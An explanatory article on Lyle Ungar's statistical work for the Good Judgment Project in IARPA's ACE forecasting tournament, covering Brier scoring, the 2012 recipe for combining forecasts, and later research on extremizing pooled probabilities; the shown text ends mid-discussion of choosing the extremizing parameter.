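# Lyle Ungar's role in the Good Judgment Project and the IARPA ACE tournament

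## The ACE tournament and the division of work on the Penn team

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a team of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, who recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events. Between 2011 and 2015 the team competed in and won a forecasting tournament organised by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The tournament was part of IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. "Aggregative" refers to combining many people's judgments into one forecast. A "contingent estimate" is intelligence jargon for a conditional forecast, such as how fast the eurozone will grow if one of its members defaults. Lyle Ungar, a machine-learning researcher at Penn, worked on combining the volunteers' judgments.

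### What IARPA asked for

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the call for proposals released in June of that year, explains the reasoning behind the programme. Many events that matter to national security have too little data behind them for a statistical model, so forecasting them requires human judgment. Earlier research had found that a mathematical combination of many independent judgments is more accurate than a single expert or a committee of experts. Two simple methods of combining judgments had proved hard to improve on. One is the plain average of everyone's probabilities, which statisticians call an unweighted linear opinion pool. The other is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on an event and the price serves as the forecast. IARPA thought researchers could develop a better method by using data about the forecasters, such as their past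 accuracy, cognitive style or attitude to risk, but nobody had yet tuned such a method on detailed records of a large crowd.

Five teams won contracts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes all five as university-based, which is slightly imprecise. IARPA's web page for the programme, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists two universities (George Mason and UC Berkeley) and three non-university organisations as prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group.

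IARPA gave every team the same questions but let each choose how to ask for judgments, how to train and motivate its forecasters, and how to combine their answers. Each team had to recruit its own forecasters, because if teams shared them, nobody could tell whether a team's accuracy came from its methods or its forecasters. Teams could not pay people for accuracy. GJP paid its volunteers a flat $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, and used leader boards as further motivation.

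The teams faced roughly 100 to 150 questions a year, and more than 500 over the four seasons. Some closed too late to count towards the season in which they opened; 85 closed in time for the first year's scores and 114 for the second's. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418 days.

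Each team sent its current forecasts to an independent evaluator every day, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The evaluator compared them with the eventual outcomes and with the forecasts of a control group. The government recruited separate forecasters for this group and took the unweighted average of their probabilities. IARPA's targets were for a team's error to be lower than the error of this average by 20% at the end of the first year, 35% at the end of the second, 50% at the end of the third and more than 50% at the end of the fourth. If the control group's error was 0.40, for example, the first-year target would be 0.32 and the third-year target 0.20. Contracts ran for one year with three optional extensions, and IARPA warned that it would not renew the contracts of teams that offered only minor improvements.

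IARPA scored only each team's final combined forecast, which matters for judging Ungar's work. A team could beat the control group by finding better forecasters, by improving ordinary ones, or by combining the same forecasts with a better method than averaging. One cannot tell from a good score alone which of these helped.

### How the scoring worked

IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score, a measure that originally served to evaluate weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, take the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event, and therefore 10% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is

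(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if it does not,

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5 each time. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who goes from 90% to 100% improves their score by 0.02 if right and worsens it by 0.38 if wrong.

The score also gives forecasters no reason to misreport what they believe. Suppose a person believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is 2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]. Its slope with respect to *q* is 4(*q* − *p*), which is zero only where *q* equals *p*, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

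A good average score takes two skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and resolution is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. A forecaster who answers 30% to every question, in a set where 30% of the events occur, has perfect calibration and no resolution. Mellers and colleagues use the standard decomposition, Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability. Variability depends on the questions, not the forecaster.

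IARPA averaged the scores over the life of each question, so teams that were right early got better (lower) scores. If the event happens, a team that stays at 50% for the first half of the question and at 90% for the second half scores (0.5 + 0.02)/2 = 0.26, while a team at 90% from the first day scores 0.02.

This daily scoring created a problem for whoever combined the forecasts, because the team had to give the evaluator a number every day. GJP's volunteers made only 1.5 predictions per question on average in the first season and 1.8 in the second, on questions that stayed open for more than three months. "They all have day jobs," Ungar told Luke Muehlhauser (2014) in *Lyle Ungar on forecasting*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On most days, the team therefore had to rely largely on forecasts that people had made days or weeks earlier, based on older news.

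### Who ran the project

GJP began as a proposal by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, a married couple who are both psychologists. Mellers studies judgment and decision-making. Tetlock had written *Expert Political Judgment*, a book on how poorly experts predict politics and how much they overrate their ability to do so. In the Luckbox magazine article *The Superforecasters*, Mellers recalls that they decided to apply to IARPA in the summer of 2009. The agency published its call a year later, so either they began early or she misremembers the year.

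By the time IARPA accepted the proposal, Mellers and Tetlock were leaving Berkeley for Penn. Some of the money had to pass through Berkeley, where Don Moore, a specialist in overconfidence, directed a group of five or ten students and faculty. The couple recruited another 20 or 25 people at Penn, and groups from Rice University, the Hebrew University and elsewhere joined later. The move probably explains why IARPA lists Berkeley as the prime contractor even though most accounts treat the team as Penn's.

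In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said it was hard to tell where Mellers's work ended and his own began, but he offered a rule of thumb: "Barb does the deep scientific work and I do the public relations." The joke understates his contribution. The author-contribution statement of the 2014 paper lists both of them under the study's concept and design.

GJP was unusual largely because the team treated the tournament as a set of experiments. It randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets. According to Omnia, a Penn publication, the political scientist Michael Horowitz helped develop questions, and Jonathan Baron, a Penn psychologist, was recruited to analyse results. Baron also worked with Ungar on the theory of combining forecasts, as did Ville Satopää, a doctoral student in statistics.

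### Ungar's background and his place on the team

Ungar's curriculum vitae from about 2018 lists a bachelor's degree from Stanford and a doctorate from MIT, both in chemical engineering. He joined Penn in 1984 as an assistant professor of chemical engineering, added an appointment in computer science in 1987, and was an associate professor of computer and information science when the tournament began. He gained an affiliation with the psychology department in 2012 and became a full professor in 2013.

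Some of Ungar's earlier work was close to what ACE required. In 1992 he published on using neural networks to forecast short, noisy data series, and he later wrote the entry on forecasting for a handbook of neural networks. In 1998 he and the statistician Dean Foster worked on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from the ratings of many others. Ungar also designed auctions, another way of getting a single result from many people's private information. Foster later joined him and Satopää on one of the GJP papers about combining probabilities. Ungar has always worked on other subjects too. The same CV lists work ranging from genomics to the language of Facebook posts, and on his current home page he describes a group that develops language processing and explainable AI for psychological and medical research.

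In descriptions of GJP from the tournament years, the leaders are Tetlock, Mellers and Moore. Ungar is not among them, although he is second of thirteen authors on the 2014 paper, after Mellers. He appears in the project's list of about thirty team members.

The grant record also supports this. In *Vita*, her curriculum vitae, Mellers (2026) lists the ACE contract for 2011 to 2015 as hers "with P. Tetlock and D. Moore" and does not mention Ungar in that entry. Ungar's own CV is weaker evidence. It lists administrative posts at Penn, including the associate directorship of a bioinformatics centre, but no post at GJP. It has no section for grants, so the contract's absence means little.

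None of these records lists a formal title for Ungar on the project, though a staffing list from the contract might. Without that list, no document supports calling him a "co-leader". "Team member" is accurate but understates his role as his colleagues described it.

The best of that testimony comes from Tetlock, who called Ungar "the top statistician for our project" in the 2015 class. He was speaking informally, but he ran the project and had no obvious reason to flatter someone who was not in the room. Omnia makes the more modest claim that Ungar "helps the team develop models of aggregation". Both descriptions put him on the statistical side, and Tetlock's ranks him first there, though it may not mean he formally led that work.

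The author-contribution statement is weak evidence of Ungar's particular role. Mellers and colleagues credit him and eleven others, every author except Tetlock, with "testing, data collection, model building, and analyses", so a reader cannot tell who built a model and who collected data. Ungar's only other credit is for revising the manuscript, along with six colleagues. The statement also covers just one paper, which is about training and teamwork and refers readers elsewhere for the algorithms.

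Most records of the algorithms concern the group's work. Tetlock credited the method for adjusting the project's combined probabilities to Mellers, Ungar "and other people". On his web page *Forecasting and group decision making*, Ungar says the team was working on how to model the way individuals and groups decide, how to transform their probabilities, and how to weight each person by confidence, expertise and cognitive style. He calls it joint work with a large team and names Mellers and Tetlock first. He uses "we" broadly. In the interview with Muehlhauser he also speaks of "our" training module, though nothing in the record suggests that he designed it.

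Fewer contributions are credited to Ungar by name. He supervised Satopää's doctorate on the theory of combining forecasts from people who have different information, and he co-authored the project's main papers on aggregation. He is first author of only one of the tournament papers in Mellers's CV, the 2012 report on the first season's methods for combining predictions.

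## The first season and the 2012 paper on combining predictions

The 2012 report is a six-page paper for a symposium on "machine aggregation of human judgment", which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in Arlington, Virginia, that November. Many of the participants came from ACE teams, according to Islamaj Dogan, Gil and colleagues (2013) in *Reports on the 2012 AAAI Fall Symposium Series*. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, asked whether forecasters should work alone, in teams or in markets, whether brief training helps them, and which formula should combine their answers. ("Mellors" is Barbara Mellers. The byline misspells her name.)

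### Twelve groups of forecasters

GJP randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three kinds of training and one of four ways of sharing information, which made twelve groups. If volunteers had chosen their own groups, the keenest might all have joined teams, and researchers could not have told whether teamwork or keenness made them accurate. The season ran from September 2011 to April 2012. Mellers and colleagues report that 2,246 people started, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and 653 traded in prediction markets.

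Some volunteers received no training. Others took a module on scenarios, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. A third group took a module on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence. Each module took about 45 minutes.

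The four ways of sharing information were:

- **Alone:** forecasters saw nobody else's estimates.
- **Crowd beliefs:** forecasters saw the spread of other people's estimates but could not communicate with them.
- **Prediction market:** forecasters traded contracts instead of stating probabilities.
- **Team:** forecasters discussed the questions online and had to justify their estimates to each other. Ungar and colleagues give the team size as 15 to 20, while Mellers and colleagues say up to 25.

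Each team member submitted a personal forecast, and the team did not have to agree on a number. GJP therefore needed a formula to combine a team's forecasts, just as it did for people working alone.

Ungar and colleagues write that forecasters got no financial reward, by which they presumably mean none beyond the flat payment.

Training and teamwork both made individual forecasters more accurate. The table gives the average Brier scores that Mellers and colleagues report for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open at least a month. Lower scores are better.

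| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Crowd beliefs | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

These raw scores are a rough guide, because forecasters chose which questions to answer and some questions were easier than others. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for that, forecasters with probability training did better than those with scenario training, who did better than those with no training. Seeing other people's estimates also helped, which surprised Ungar and colleagues a little, because psychologists' work on anchoring suggests that people stay close to the first number they see.

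None of these scores measures a combined forecast. They describe the raw material that the aggregation formula had to work with.

### The recipe

Ungar and colleagues built the combined forecast in four steps.

They first weighted each forecaster by test results, so that people who scored well counted for more. Before the season, volunteers had taken Raven's test (an IQ test made up of visual patterns), a numeracy test, a political knowledge test and a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. They had also filled in personality questionnaires.

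The second step reduced the weight of old forecasts by exponential decay, with a time constant of "a couple days". If this means two days, in the usual sense of the term, the weight of a forecast *t* days old is multiplied by *e*^(−*t*/2). A two-day-old forecast keeps 37% of its weight and a week-old one about 3%.

Using only the current day's forecasts was a poor alternative because so few came in. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, analysed 166 yes-or-no questions from the first two seasons and found that the average question received about 13.5 new forecasts a day. The first season had nine groups of people stating probabilities, so that rate would give each group only one or two new forecasts per question per day. Decay gives recent forecasts more weight while still using the older ones.

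The third step was to take the weighted average. Suppose one person forecast 90% today and another, with equal weight, forecast 50% four days ago. The plain average is 70%. With a two-day time constant, the older forecast keeps 14% of its weight, and the average rises to 85%.

Finally, they extremized the average, which means they moved it away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. If *p* is the average, the new forecast is

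*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) give the project's formula in this form in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later study of GJP data. When *a* is 1, the forecast does not change, and larger values move it closer to 0 or 1. Ungar and colleagues used values of about 3 to 4.

In terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the formula simply raises the odds to the power *a*. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With *a* = 3, the new odds are 2.33³ = 12.7, which is a probability of 0.93. Similarly, 0.60 becomes 0.77 and 0.90 becomes 0.999, while 0.50 does not change. Forecasts below 0.50 move down by the same amounts, so 0.30 becomes 0.07.

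### What extremizing risks

Raising a forecast from 70% to 93% is a large change to make without new information about the event. The Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.01 if the event happens and worsens from 0.98 to 1.72 if it doesn't. The possible loss of 0.74 is more than four times the possible gain of 0.17, so the change improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 81% of the time.

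That threshold is the midpoint between 0.70 and 0.93, and the same rule holds for any change of forecast. If events of some kind happen with frequency *f*, someone who always says *p* has an expected Brier score of 2[(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)]. Only the first term depends on the forecast, so whichever number lies closer to *f* gets the better score. Extremizing therefore works only when the crowd's average is systematically too cautious, and by a wide margin. (Jonathan Baron, Ungar and others later explained why averages tend to be, in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.)

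One first-season question shows how extremizing can go wrong. The question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. GJP's best forecasters started at roughly 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. A steady forecast of 20% would have scored 1.28 on this question. Extremized with *a* = 3, that forecast would have been 1.5% and scored a worse 1.94. Had nobody died, extremizing would have improved the score by only 0.08, so it takes about eight uneventful questions of this kind to offset one such surprise.

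Ungar and colleagues justify their choice of *a* by saying individual predictions are closer to 0.5 than they should be. But in the same season, Mellers and colleagues checked more than 83,000 forecasts on yes-or-no questions and found that people were somewhat overconfident, with or without training. When people said they were 100% sure in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. The two results are compatible only if the average of many forecasts can be too cautious even when the individual forecasts are too bold. This can happen because averaging pulls disagreeing forecasts towards the middle. The case for extremizing therefore depends on how the average behaves, and the 2012 wording about individuals is probably wrong.

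### Which steps helped

To separate the effects of the test-based weights, the decay and the extremizing, Ungar and colleagues added each one to the plain average on its own, then added all three together. They repeated this for people working alone, people who saw the crowd's forecasts, and teams.

Extremizing helped most, followed by decay and then the test-based weights. Ungar and colleagues call the weak result for the tests good news, since most organisations that want to combine forecasts have no IQ scores for their forecasters. They also report that forecasters differed in skill, and that the strong ones had higher test scores, knew more about politics and made more predictions. The test-based weights probably helped little because a test score is a weak guide to who will be right about a given question.

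GJP's volunteers rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, but Ungar and colleagues found only a marginal benefit from using the ratings. People had some idea of when they were ignorant but were poor at judging how they compared with everyone else. The scale also did little to identify experts, since people gave themselves a 5 only 2% of the time in the data that Satopää and colleagues analysed.

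The order of the steps also mattered, as extremizing each person's forecast and then averaging did much worse than averaging first. Suppose three people say 90%, 70% and 50%. Their average is 70%, which becomes 93% when extremized with *a* = 3. If one extremizes first, the three forecasts become 99.9%, 93% and 50%, and their average is only 81%. The person at 50% may know nothing about the question, but extremizing leaves that forecast unchanged, so it still lowers the average.

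Averaging the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) instead of the probabilities avoids this problem. Extremizing multiplies log-odds by *a*, so doing it before or after averaging gives the same result. Ungar and colleagues considered using log-odds but found that they did poorly in practice, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so one person who is certain can override everyone else's forecasts.

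Others at the symposium were keener on log-odds. In *Wanted* (2012), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who belonged to a rival ACE team, listed averaging in log-odds among the methods the programme had shown to be useful. A comment under the post attributes one result to an unpublished GJP paper that Ungar presented, which is slight evidence that he spoke for the project on this subject. The disagreement may have been more about how to handle extreme answers than about the method itself. By the fourth season GJP had well-tuned versions of both approaches, and Atanasov and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between them.

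The median, the middle forecast when they are sorted, came a close second to extremizing the average. If three people say 90% and two say 50%, the average is 74% but the median is 90%, so the median can give a bold forecast without any extremizing. It also has no parameter like *a* to tune. The median's strong showing may be the paper's most useful result for someone who has a crowd of forecasters but no record of past questions on which to tune a formula.

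### Teams against markets

Ungar and colleagues conclude that teams were "the clear winner, beating the prediction markets", but their summary chart shows the teams ahead only when the full method for combining forecasts was used. The plain average of the team members' forecasts did worse than the markets.

Whether teams did better than markets therefore depended on the formula for combining the teams' forecasts. Comparing a plain average with a market price is arguably unfair to the teams, because the average gives a forecast from two months ago as much weight as one from this morning, and a careless guess as much as a researched one. A market price changes with each new trade, and confident traders can bet more, so the market does some of the weighting and updating that a statistician has to do for a team's forecasts.

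The comparison may also be unfair in the other direction. Ungar and colleagues applied the recipe to the team forecasts but describe no similar adjustment to the market price. Extremizing the price might have narrowed the gap. Still, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reported the same reversal in a later two-season experiment.

The same chart shows that the choice of people also matters. When the forecasts of people working independently were simply averaged, GJP's own volunteers did better than a pool that the caption describes as "less good (or less involved)". The caption does not identify this pool, but it may well be IARPA's control group.

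### How far to trust the recipe

All of these results come from one season with 85 scored questions. That is a small number for choosing between formulas, particularly when a single surprise can hurt an extremized forecast's score as much as it did in the China Sea example. Thousands of forecasts on the same question do not help much, because they all depend on the same outcome. Ungar and colleagues show the size of the effects in charts and give no scores in the text. They also do not describe a test on questions kept out of the fitting, so some of the benefit may come from tuning the method to the questions they used to judge it. They do say that the results were not very sensitive to the exact settings, which is somewhat reassuring.

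The weakest part of the method is the value of *a*. Ungar and his coauthors write that there is no reason to believe 3 to 4 is best for every problem, and they give a case where it would probably be wrong. If every forecaster gives the same answer, one could argue for leaving the average alone. Suppose everyone says 70% because they have all read the same poll. Their agreement then adds no information beyond the poll, and pushing the forecast to 93% would be a mistake. When the paper came out, they were still studying how much to extremize forecasts for different questions.

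GJP later changed most of the settings. In the fourth season, according to Atanasov and colleagues, the weights depended mainly on people's past accuracy, which the team could not yet measure when the first season began. The most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams got about 16 times the weight of one with middling accuracy. The formula for those teams used only the most recent 20% of forecasts instead of applying exponential decay.

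The biggest change was to *a*. After fitting it to three seasons of data, the project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters, the top 2% of performers from earlier seasons. An average of 70% becomes 78% when *a* is 1.5 and 75% when it is 1.32, compared with 93% or more under the 2012 settings. The better weights may explain part of the drop in *a*, because GJP set it last, after weighting the forecasters, and an average that already favours the best forecasters probably needs to be moved less far from 50%.

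## Why pooled forecasts should be more extreme: the work of 2013 to 2017

By the end of 2012 the GJP researchers had evidence that extremizing improved their combined forecasts, but no good explanation of why it worked even though the individual forecasters were somewhat overconfident. Over the next few years Ungar, Baron, Satopää and others developed an explanation and used it to derive new formulas.

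### How an average can be too cautious

Suppose the right forecast for an event is 50% before anyone looks at the evidence. Two people then examine independent pieces of evidence, and each says 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 5.44, a probability of about 84%. Extremizing the average of 70% with *a* = 2 gives the same answer. If both people had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, so 70% would be right and *a* should be 1.

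In the case with separate evidence, both people can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that the events either of them puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. But when they both say 70%, the event happens 84% of the time, so their average is too cautious.

This can be true even if both people are overconfident. Suppose each person's evidence supports 70% but each says 80%. Their average of 80% is still about four points too low.

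GJP's forecasters were only mildly overconfident. Mellers and colleagues describe the forecasters' calibration as "remarkably good" overall. In their time-series paper, Satopää and colleagues cite a theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting that an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident unless the forecasters always agree. Satopää and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from a group's underconfidence.

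Averaging is still better than picking one person at random. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a short proof that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Suppose two people say 90% and 50%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09.

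### Missing information and random error

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Ungar and their coauthors argue that two effects pull average forecasts towards 0.5. One comes from missing information, as in the example above. Forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence, so they hedge, but they don't allow for what the others have seen.

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues quote a case from that paper in which every forecaster says 60%, each from different information. Someone who knew all of it "would have a right to much higher confidence". If five forecasters started at 50% and had independent evidence, the correct combined forecast would be 88%. The 2012 paper's argument for not adjusting a unanimous average therefore holds only if the forecasters used the same evidence.

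The other effect comes from random error near the ends of the probability scale. If the evidence justifies 95%, a forecaster can be at most five points too high but up to 95 points too low, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose one person says 95%, another overstates the odds by a factor of four and says 98.7%, and a third understates them by the same factor and says 82.6%. The average of the three is 92.1%, but the median is 95%, and averaging the log-odds also gives 95%.

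Random error therefore lowers the mean here but not the median, while missing information makes both too cautious, so in principle researchers can separate the two effects. Any extremizing required for the median is a sign of missing information, and the mean may require more because of random error.

Some recent comparisons support the point about random error. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the median and mean of human forecasts on a benchmark of 498 questions. The median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159 for members of the public, compared with 0.111 and 0.112 for superforecasters. (Papers on combining forecasts often count only the squared error on the event itself, which halves the scores from IARPA's formula, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.) The larger gap for the public is what one would expect if their forecasts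 contained more random error. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also reports that the median generally did better than the mean in forecasting-tournament data, and attributes this to the median's lower sensitivity to outliers.

### The logit model

"Logit" is another name for log-odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, with Ungar as the last author, derived a formula from a simple model of how experts estimate probabilities. It averages the log-odds of the forecasts, multiplies the result by *a* and converts it back into a probability. For *n* people whose forecasts correspond to odds of *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, this means

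combined odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(*a*/*n*)

If two people forecast 90% and 60%, their odds are 9 and 1.5. With *a* = 1 the combined odds are 3.67, or 79%. With *a* = 2 they are 13.5, or 93%. A weighted average of the two forecasts can't be higher than 90%, but 93% is the right answer if the two people have independent evidence and started from 50%.

The formula has only one number to fit, *a*, so it is less likely to fit noise in past data. Satopää and colleagues tested it on forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events, and it did better than several widely used methods. However, 69 events is a small sample for estimating *a* precisely.

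When a question has more than two possible answers, averaging the log-odds separately for each answer can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from the online post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. Extremizing with *a* = 2 makes this worse, lowering each probability to 19% and the total to 56%.

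The objection is correct, but one can get around it by rescaling the results, or by choosing one outcome as a reference and modeling the others relative to it, as Satopää and colleagues suggest in the time-series paper. Most ACE questions had only two possible answers, so the problem was minor for GJP.

### Forecasts from different days

The time-series paper replaces the decay in the 2012 recipe with a model of how opinion changes while a question is open. Its data come from 2,365 people. On a typical question, more than half of the participants made only one forecast, so standard time-series methods, which need regular observations, did not apply.

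Satopää and colleagues assume that there is a "crowd belief", which nobody observes directly, and that each forecast is a noisy and possibly biased reading of it. In terms of log-odds, the model is

forecast = *b* × crowd belief + noise

crowd belief today = *γ* × crowd belief yesterday + random change

If *b* is below 1, people's forecasts are closer to 50% than the crowd belief is. If *γ* is above 1, the belief drifts towards certainty as the deadline approaches. The researchers estimate the belief with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter still works on days with few or no forecasts.

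The forecasts alone cannot determine how extreme the crowd belief should be, because doubling the belief and halving *b* fits them equally well. Satopää and colleagues therefore used questions with known outcomes to choose the scale that gave the best scores. This calibration step is a form of extremizing, since it multiplies all the log-odds by the same number. Each of the 166 questions had received at least one forecast of 0% and at least one of 100%. The researchers changed these to 1% and 99% to avoid infinite log-odds.

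They fitted each method that needed fitting on about nine-tenths of the questions and scored it on the rest, repeating this until every question had been used for scoring once. The table gives the average scores, weighting each question equally.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Time-series model with calibration | 0.082 |
| Simpler time-series model without calibration | 0.089 |
| Log-odds average with decay and extremizing | 0.090 |
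| Probability average with decay and extremizing | 0.091 |
| Probability average with decay only | 0.102 |

The best model's error was 20% lower than that of the average with decay alone. The three methods in the middle are too close to rank with confidence, because scores varied widely between questions.

The test also showed that a fitted amount of extremizing may not carry over to new questions. One version of the model, which estimated the scale and the crowd belief together, was well calibrated on the questions used to fit it but overconfident on new ones. Satopää and colleagues think overconfidence also hurt the two methods that combined decay with extremizing.

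On questions that lasted 30 days or less, the overconfident version nevertheless had the best score. These questions involved little uncertainty, so bold forecasts usually scored well. A team that tuned *a* on easy questions could therefore extremize too much on hard ones.

The model also gave a separate value of *b* for each level of self-rated expertise. All five groups were underconfident, and those who rated themselves as more expert were generally less underconfident. This fits the missing-information explanation, since people who know more about a question have less reason to hedge.

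### How much information forecasters share

None of these methods measures how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show why this matters with an example about coins. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, flips it and gets heads, so the probability that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters saw that same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin and both came up heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in both cases, so no one can tell from the forecasts alone which answer is right.

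Their model represents everything that affects the outcome as a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives the correct probability based on that part. In the simplest version, *N* people each use a share *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion *λ* of their information in common. The right amount of extremizing is then

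multiplier = *g* × √[(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *gδ*)], where *g* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*]

This multiplier plays the same role as *a*, but on the probit scale, which stretches probabilities near 0 and 1 much as log-odds do. The table applies the formula to ten people who each use a tenth of the pool and whose forecasts, averaged on that scale, come to 60%.

| Information in common | Multiplier | Combined forecast |
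|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 97% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 61% |

The same average can therefore justify a final forecast anywhere from almost the average itself to near certainty. Using a single value of *a* for every question is a compromise between questions on which people know different things and questions on which they have all read the same news.

The model can estimate *δ* and *λ* from the forecasts on a single question, so *a* doesn't have to be fitted to the outcomes of old questions. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that people are well informed, and forecasts close to each other suggest that people share information. But this method relies heavily on the model's assumptions. People with separate evidence can also give identical forecasts, as the coin example shows, and the method would then extremize too little. The model also assumes that everyone is calibrated and that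 the starting probability is 50%.

The paper reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs "very little or no extremizing". It explains that superforecasters know a lot and share it with their teammates, so each person's forecast already reflects most of what the team knows. GJP later chose a lower *a* for these teams, which fits this explanation.

The paper's own test slightly complicates the claim. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to 44 superforecasters and 123 events from the second season. It scored 0.123, better than the plain average (0.132) and the average of the log-odds (0.128). The model extremizes whenever forecasts differ, so some extremizing seems to have helped even with superforecasters. One likely reason is that the test combined forecasts from several teams, since an average of 24 people forecast each event and a superforecaster team had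 12 members. People on different teams had fewer chances to share what they knew. The sample is small, and the paper presents the test as a simple illustration, not a thorough evaluation.

### Base rates and anti-extremizing

GJP's formulas move forecasts away from 50%, but 50% is often a poor starting point. Only 23 of the 123 events in the superforecaster test happened, or 19%. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that "extreme" should mean far from the base rate, or how often such events happen. They give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

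Extremizing away from the base rate rather than from 50% can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose two people with independent evidence both put the chance of rain in Phoenix at 30%, well above the base rate. Combining their evidence raises the forecast to 62%, while extremizing away from 50% with *a* = 2 lowers it to 16%.

Ungar accepted a version of this point for forecasts of quantities, such as prices. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose moving the average forecast away from the marginal mean, the value one would expect before seeing any forecasts.

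Another difficulty is that shared evidence can make the average too extreme. Suppose two people start at 50% and see a poll that justifies 80%. Each then finds separate evidence against the event and lowers their forecast to 70%. Someone who had seen the poll and both pieces of new evidence would say 58%. The average of 70% is too high because each person has allowed for only one of the two reasons for doubt.

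In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues call making an average forecast less extreme "antiextremizing". Their method uses a model of the experts' information to estimate the right way to combine their forecasts. It made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and did so much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

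These figures are a serious objection to extremizing every forecast by default, but they don't show that GJP was wrong to extremize. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremeness from the base rate, so some of their antiextremized forecasts may have moved further from 50%. The 2017 version of their work also used statistical and machine-learning models' forecasts of loan defaults and faulty used cars. Models trained on the same data are likely to share more information than thousands of volunteers reading different news.

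### Choosing *a* for new questions

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, worried that researchers who choose *a* after seeing the outcomes may be fitting it to noise. He tested a value that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory, which is about 1.73 for large groups. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for the value that performs best in the worst case, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before.

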